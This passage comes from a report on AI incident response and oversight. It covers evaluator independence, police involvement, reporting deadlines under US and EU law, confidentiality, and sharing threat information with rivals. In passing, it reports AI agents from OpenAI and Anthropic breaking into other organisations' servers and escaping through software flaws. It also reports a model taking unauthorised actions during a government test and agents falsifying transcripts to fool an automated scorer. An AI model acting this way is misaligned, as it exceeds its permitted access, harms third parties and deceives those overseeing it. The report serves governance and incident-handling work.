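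But readers have to take the disagreement largely on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Opinions from other experts would be most useful when the evidence is this ambiguous, but the redactions prevent those experts from assessing it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the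 independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to decline the work.

Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors for writing something unwelcome, while Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. The point about staffing is also reasonable, since six people at one company are a large share of the about 26 technical staff METR lists. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR's published disagreement shows that evaluators without formal power can still publicly say things the company would rather not hear.

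Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would make the field less dependent on METR's relationships. But a company could then more easily pick the evaluator that asks for the least, unless all of them insist on similar terms.

Incident reports should need fewer redactions than assessments of a company's research. Anthropic's worry about helping other developers may apply to details of how it trains models, but much less to a record of a model breaking into someone else's server. An agreement could list in advance the kinds of information a company may remove, and require the company to give a short reason for each redaction within a fixed number of days.

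The company and the investigators could also appoint a referee, bound by confidentiality, to read both versions and publish an opinion on whether the public one is fair. The referee should see the investigators' first draft as well, because comparing drafts is the only way to detect changes in tone. A referee who doesn't need future access would have less reason to soften criticism.

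## Governments, reporting deadlines and other AI companies

A company can negotiate with a hired firm or an independent evaluator, but it has little say over what a government does with its information. It may approach a government for help or because a law requires a report, and one contact rarely serves both purposes. Calling the FBI doesn't fulfill a duty to report to a European privacy regulator, and filing a form with California's emergency services office won't bring anyone to examine a server. Seeking help and reporting overlap when lives are at risk, because California then requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

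### What governments can do that a hired firm cannot

An incident response firm that traces stolen weights to a rented server can only ask the hosting company for its records. Police can get a court order for the records, seize the server, arrest the thief and ask foreign police to do the same. These requests often take months, but police can usually get a hosting company to preserve its records in the meantime.

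National cyber agencies receive reports from many victims and have intelligence that private firms cannot buy. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses incident reports to identify attack campaigns and warn likely targets. On its new form, launched on 9 November, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. An AI agent that uses valid credentials to delete its owner's database does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

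AI security institutes, such as Britain's, can test what a stolen or misbehaving model can do, sometimes using classified knowledge of weapons that private evaluators lack. They generally cannot force anyone to cooperate. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models noted on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that the British institute has no regulation to enforce but has hired leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An institute can also have a stake in an incident, as the British one did when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the institute's test.

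A company that accepts help from the police gives up control. Police decide what to pursue and whom to tell, and they may ask the company to leave an intruder alone for a while so they can watch the intruder. Prosecutors may present the evidence in open court, where the company has no right to redact it. The company also can't call off the investigation, because American prosecutors, not victims, decide whether to bring charges.

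A company whose own model caused the harm may be a suspect as well as a witness, so it should speak to a lawyer before calling the police unless someone is in danger. It will probably still need to hire a firm to rebuild its servers, because the police don't do that work.

### OpenAI in 2023 and Hugging Face in 2026

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

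The executives reportedly saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no links to another country's government. That belief was a poor reason to leave out intelligence agencies, which are much better placed than a company to discover whether a hacker works for a foreign state. The executives may still have been right about the hacker, and nobody has shown that calling the FBI would have changed anything.

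When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, it did not know who was responsible or which model the attacker had used. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists while analyzing the logs itself.

Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. At the time, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment on the incident.

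Given what each company knew at the time, Hugging Face made the better choice. An unidentified attacker had taken its credentials and could still attack others, and if Hugging Face had waited to identify the attacker, the police might have lost evidence on outside servers. The drawback was that it could no longer settle the matter privately with OpenAI, even if both companies wanted to. That seems minor for a victim, but a developer whose own model is responsible might weigh it differently.

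### The deadlines as of December 2026

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger and deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers to a state office | 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did; the same 24-hour rule | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
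| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, from becoming aware of the model's involvement | In use; the Commission could enforce the underlying law from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, mostly to national authorities | Normally no more than 15 days from becoming aware | Applies from 2 August 2026, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
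| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that control personal data to a data protection regulator | 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach | In force; the Commission has proposed 96 hours |
| SEC disclosure rule | Listed companies to the public | Four business days from deciding that an incident is material | In force; industry groups want it repealed |
| US critical infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Covered organisations to CISA | 72 hours from reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours from paying a ransom | Not in force; still under White House review on 10 November |

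Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that under California's law, theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts as a critical safety incident. A developer could therefore lose its most valuable model to a foreign intelligence service and have nothing to report to California until somebody is hurt.

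Another category in the statute, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI come close to this description, though OpenAI could reasonably argue that small trials aimed mostly at an automated scorer do not meet it.

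New York's law largely follows California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* identifies its much shorter reporting deadline as one of the main differences. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

The EU's Code is the most relevant to a stolen model. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. They have two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 if someone dies, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must keep their incident records for at least five years, so a clause requiring a specialist to delete data should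 never apply to the only copy.

The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or lending. As *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains, the EU has deferred the main rules for those systems, so Article 73 has little to apply to for now.

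For a company that only uses AI models, the shortest deadline is usually the GDPR's 72 hours. It applies when an incident exposes, destroys or alters personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Stolen weights might qualify even if no database was touched, because the EU's data protection regulators said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The Commission has proposed giving companies 96 hours and requiring them to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk (Taylor Wessing, 2025). EU regulators supported both changes in February 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*), but the 72-hour deadline applies until a new law takes effect.

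The SEC, the US markets regulator, requires a public filing, so its rule is the most awkward for a company still responding to an intrusion. Banking associations petitioned for repeal in May 2025, arguing among other things that publication conflicts with confidential reporting to other agencies (summarised by LexBlog). In April 2026 they again asked for repeal or much narrower rules (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). In September, Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* listed cybersecurity among the disclosures that the SEC might propose to cut back.

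The SEC rule also gives a listed company a reason to call the FBI early. The company may delay its filing if the US attorney general decides that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Otherwise the filing is due within four business days, which is very little time to get that decision from officials who don't already know about the incident.

CISA published its draft of the critical infrastructure rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The draft would cover most larger companies in critical sectors, including information technology, so a big AI developer would probably have to report incidents. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, and the final version may be narrower. According to Mascellino, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA for now.

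### What starts the clock

All of these deadlines can start before there is a final report. New York's is the easiest for an outsider to trigger, because the developer only has to learn facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An investigator or a journalist could supply those facts in a phone call. The EU's Code has a similarly low threshold, since signatories must report a link between their model and the harm if they suspect it "with reasonable likelihood".

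Under the GDPR, regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. They allow a short investigation after a first warning, but that period has probably ended once a specialist tells the company that an intruder opened customer files. A supplier that processes data for the company must tell it about a breach without undue delay, and the company's 72 hours to report normally start when the supplier tells it.

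California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A clear finding from a hired specialist would almost certainly count as discovery, although a developer might dispute whether a vague early suspicion does. The SEC's four-day deadline runs instead from when the company decides that the incident matters to investors. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, so leaving a specialist's findings unread doesn't give it more time.

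Having the specialist report to lawyers doesn't pause any of these reporting deadlines, and the company may miss one if the lawyers hold back a finding while they discuss its wording. The retainer should therefore require the specialist's firm to pass on certain findings immediately, such as exposed personal data, stolen weights or an injury, and both sides should record the time of each briefing.

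For OpenAI, the Code's five-day reporting period might have started on 20 July, when responders found credentials showing that its own models were responsible. It would then have ended on 25 July. OpenAI had not learned this from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report. It could have disputed how the Code applies to an unreleased model, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already public.

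### A worked timeline

Suppose a listed American developer that has signed the EU's Code notices a suspicious transfer on Monday 1 February 2027 and calls its incident response firm the same morning. The firm expects to deliver its final report on day 30.

| Day | What happens | Filing that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The firm starts work | None yet |
| 1 (Tuesday, 3 p.m.) | The firm says by telephone that an intruder opened European customers' conversations and probably copied the weights | GDPR notice by 3 p.m. on day 4; first report under the Code by day 6 |
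| 3 (Thursday) | Executives decide that the incident is material to investors | SEC filing by day 9 |
| 21 (Monday) | Police say that criminals using the stolen model have injured a factory worker | New York report by day 24; California report by day 36 |
| 30 (Wednesday) | The firm delivers its final report | None |
| 34 (Sunday) | The incident is still unresolved | Updated report under the Code, if the first went in on day 6 |

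A company that waited for the final report would meet California's deadline for a first filing but miss the other four. If the criminals still posed an imminent danger on day 21, the company would also have 24 hours to make sure a suitable authority knew. If the critical infrastructure rule had taken effect and covered the company, it would probably also have to report to CISA by day 4.

First filings can be incomplete. The GDPR allows a company to provide information in stages. Under the Code, signatories note what they don't yet know, update an unresolved case at least every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California and New York accept amended reports, and the SEC requires an amendment when missing details become available.

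Early filings can also be wrong, as Okta's first count of affected customers was, and correcting a public filing is embarrassing. On day 4 the developer should write that it has confirmed that some conversations were accessed and doesn't yet know how many people they concern. It shouldn't guess a number, even if the form has a field for one. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier to write a frank first report, though it wouldn't stop a customer from suing.

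Short deadlines can disrupt the response, since the people who can answer a regulator's questions are often the ones containing the damage. A company can reduce this disruption by assigning one lawyer and one engineer to write the filings, and by preparing drafts before any incident.

### How confidential a filing is

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the emergency services office or the attorney general may still send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reports that lawmakers may receive versions without material that companies call trade secrets. New York has a similar exemption but tells its office to consider passing reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue over violations, so a confidential report can still lead to a penalty.

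Both states will publish anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Anonymity will be hard to achieve in such a small industry. The EU's Code was written on the assumption that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow its rules for the most advanced models, so a summary that mentions a stolen model would leave few candidates for the company involved.

Outsiders may also report an incident before the company does. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES invites members of the public to submit critical safety incidents confidentially through the same portal as developers. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have used the portal, although the office doesn't have to review reports from the public.

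The AI Act places confidentiality duties on the EU authorities that receive reports under the Code, but these duties don't prevent break-ins. The experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned that reports may leak data and that attackers may target the reporting systems. The company should therefore leave passwords, full transcripts and the working details of unfixed flaws out of the first report, and offer to show them under supervision if asked.

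CISA can use a federal programme for critical infrastructure information to protect voluntary reports from disclosure. The protection covers only what the company submits, so a subpoena like Alabama's could still reach the company's own copies of the same logs.

### The 2015 law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies that voluntarily share technical information about threats with the government or one another. Lawyers often call the act CISA, but it is separate from the agency with the same initials. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the act's main benefits as limits on liability, exemption from freedom of information requests, and an assurance that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing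 framework in omnibus bill* (2026) also lists protection under antitrust (competition) law.

The US cyber threat-sharing law has become unreliable because Congress keeps extending it for short periods. It lapsed at the end of September 2025 until Congress restored it that November, and lapsed again for a few days after 30 January 2026. It now runs until 11 December 2026 under a stopgap measure, and banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

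A company that discovers an incident on Monday 7 December can count on the law's protection only until that Friday. Information it shares before then should stay protected, because the law will still apply to earlier actions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse, which is still sensible. A confidentiality agreement with each recipient would replace part of the protection, but a private contract cannot exempt the company from antitrust law or the information from freedom of information requests.

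The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", terms Congress wrote with ordinary attacks in mind. The address of a server that received stolen weights easily fits these terms, as does a flaw that an agent used to escape. A finding that a particular training method makes models more willing to deceive probably doesn't, though it may be more useful to another developer. The company also has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, so it can't send raw transcripts.

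### OpenAI's notice to JFrog

OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw in Artifactory on 6 July, although none of the deadlines above required it to. The notice was one of the quickest steps in OpenAI's response, and one of the most useful because JFrog's other customers were running the same software.

OpenAI also told people in a sensible order. JFrog had known for 15 days when OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. The Record noted that even then, OpenAI did not name the software and described it only as a package registry proxy. Naming it earlier would have told attackers where to look. But customers who don't know about a flaw can't take precautions, such as disconnecting the server, so the silence is justified only while the maker is actively working on a fix.

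Reporting the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, did not protect OpenAI, because the agents soon found another flaw. Such a report need not reveal much about the incident. The maker needs to know which version is affected, how the flaw works and any evidence that someone has used it, but not the name of the model or what it did next. It is unclear how much OpenAI told JFrog about its agents.

When a company tells a supplier about a flaw, the supplier may now face a reporting deadline too. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties were due to begin on 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. The company should therefore tell the supplier clearly whether it has seen the flaw used in an attack or only suspects that it could be.

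### Sharing with rival developers

Other AI developers may be running the same vulnerable software, hiring the same testing firm or training models that misbehave in the same ways. Anthropic, for instance, searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, and then notified the organisations its models had broken into. If the first of Irregular's clients to notice a problem had privately warned the others, they might have checked sooner.

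The Frontier Model Forum is the most obvious channel for warning other AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Membership is limited to large developers, so a hospital or bank whose agent has been hijacked would have to hear about a warning some other way.

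The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 proposed a broader information-sharing and analysis centre for AI, but it is unclear whether the centre is operating yet. Banks, utilities and other industries have long had such centres, which collect members' reports, remove the names and circulate warnings. Mondaq's *President Trump Approves Short Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) says the renewal settled doubts about companies' participation in them, so a lapse would presumably bring those doubts back. In Europe, the Code encourages signatories to cooperate on assessing and reducing risks, and recognises that they may sign agreements to share information while protecting sensitive material.

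Developers can reasonably worry about competition law when they exchange information with rivals, but they can easily exaggerate the risk. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause problems. A rival can learn almost nothing about prices or sales from the technical details of an attack. The 2015 law goes further while it remains in force, by exempting exchanges of threat indicators between companies from American antitrust law, but the exemption doesn't bind European regulators.

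The legal risk is greater when companies share their plans. Suppose three developers discover that their agents can escape through the same flaw. They can tell one another how the flaw works and how to detect it. But if they also agree not to release new agents until spring, they limit what customers can buy, and a court might find the agreement unlawful even if their motive was safety. Each company can still decide on its own to wait, or a government can require all of them to.

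Commercial rivalry probably holds back more information than the law does. If a developer admits that an agent escaped, its competitors' sales staff can tell customers, and removing the developer's name helps little when the forum has only a few members. Public disclosure avoids the legal problem and reaches everyone, as OpenAI's announcement reached Anthropic, but it usually has to wait until someone has fixed the flaw. A private warning is most valuable before then. Lawyers can approve a short template in advance, with fields for the affected software, the signs of attack and the suggested defence, so that an engineer can send a warning without waiting for a meeting.
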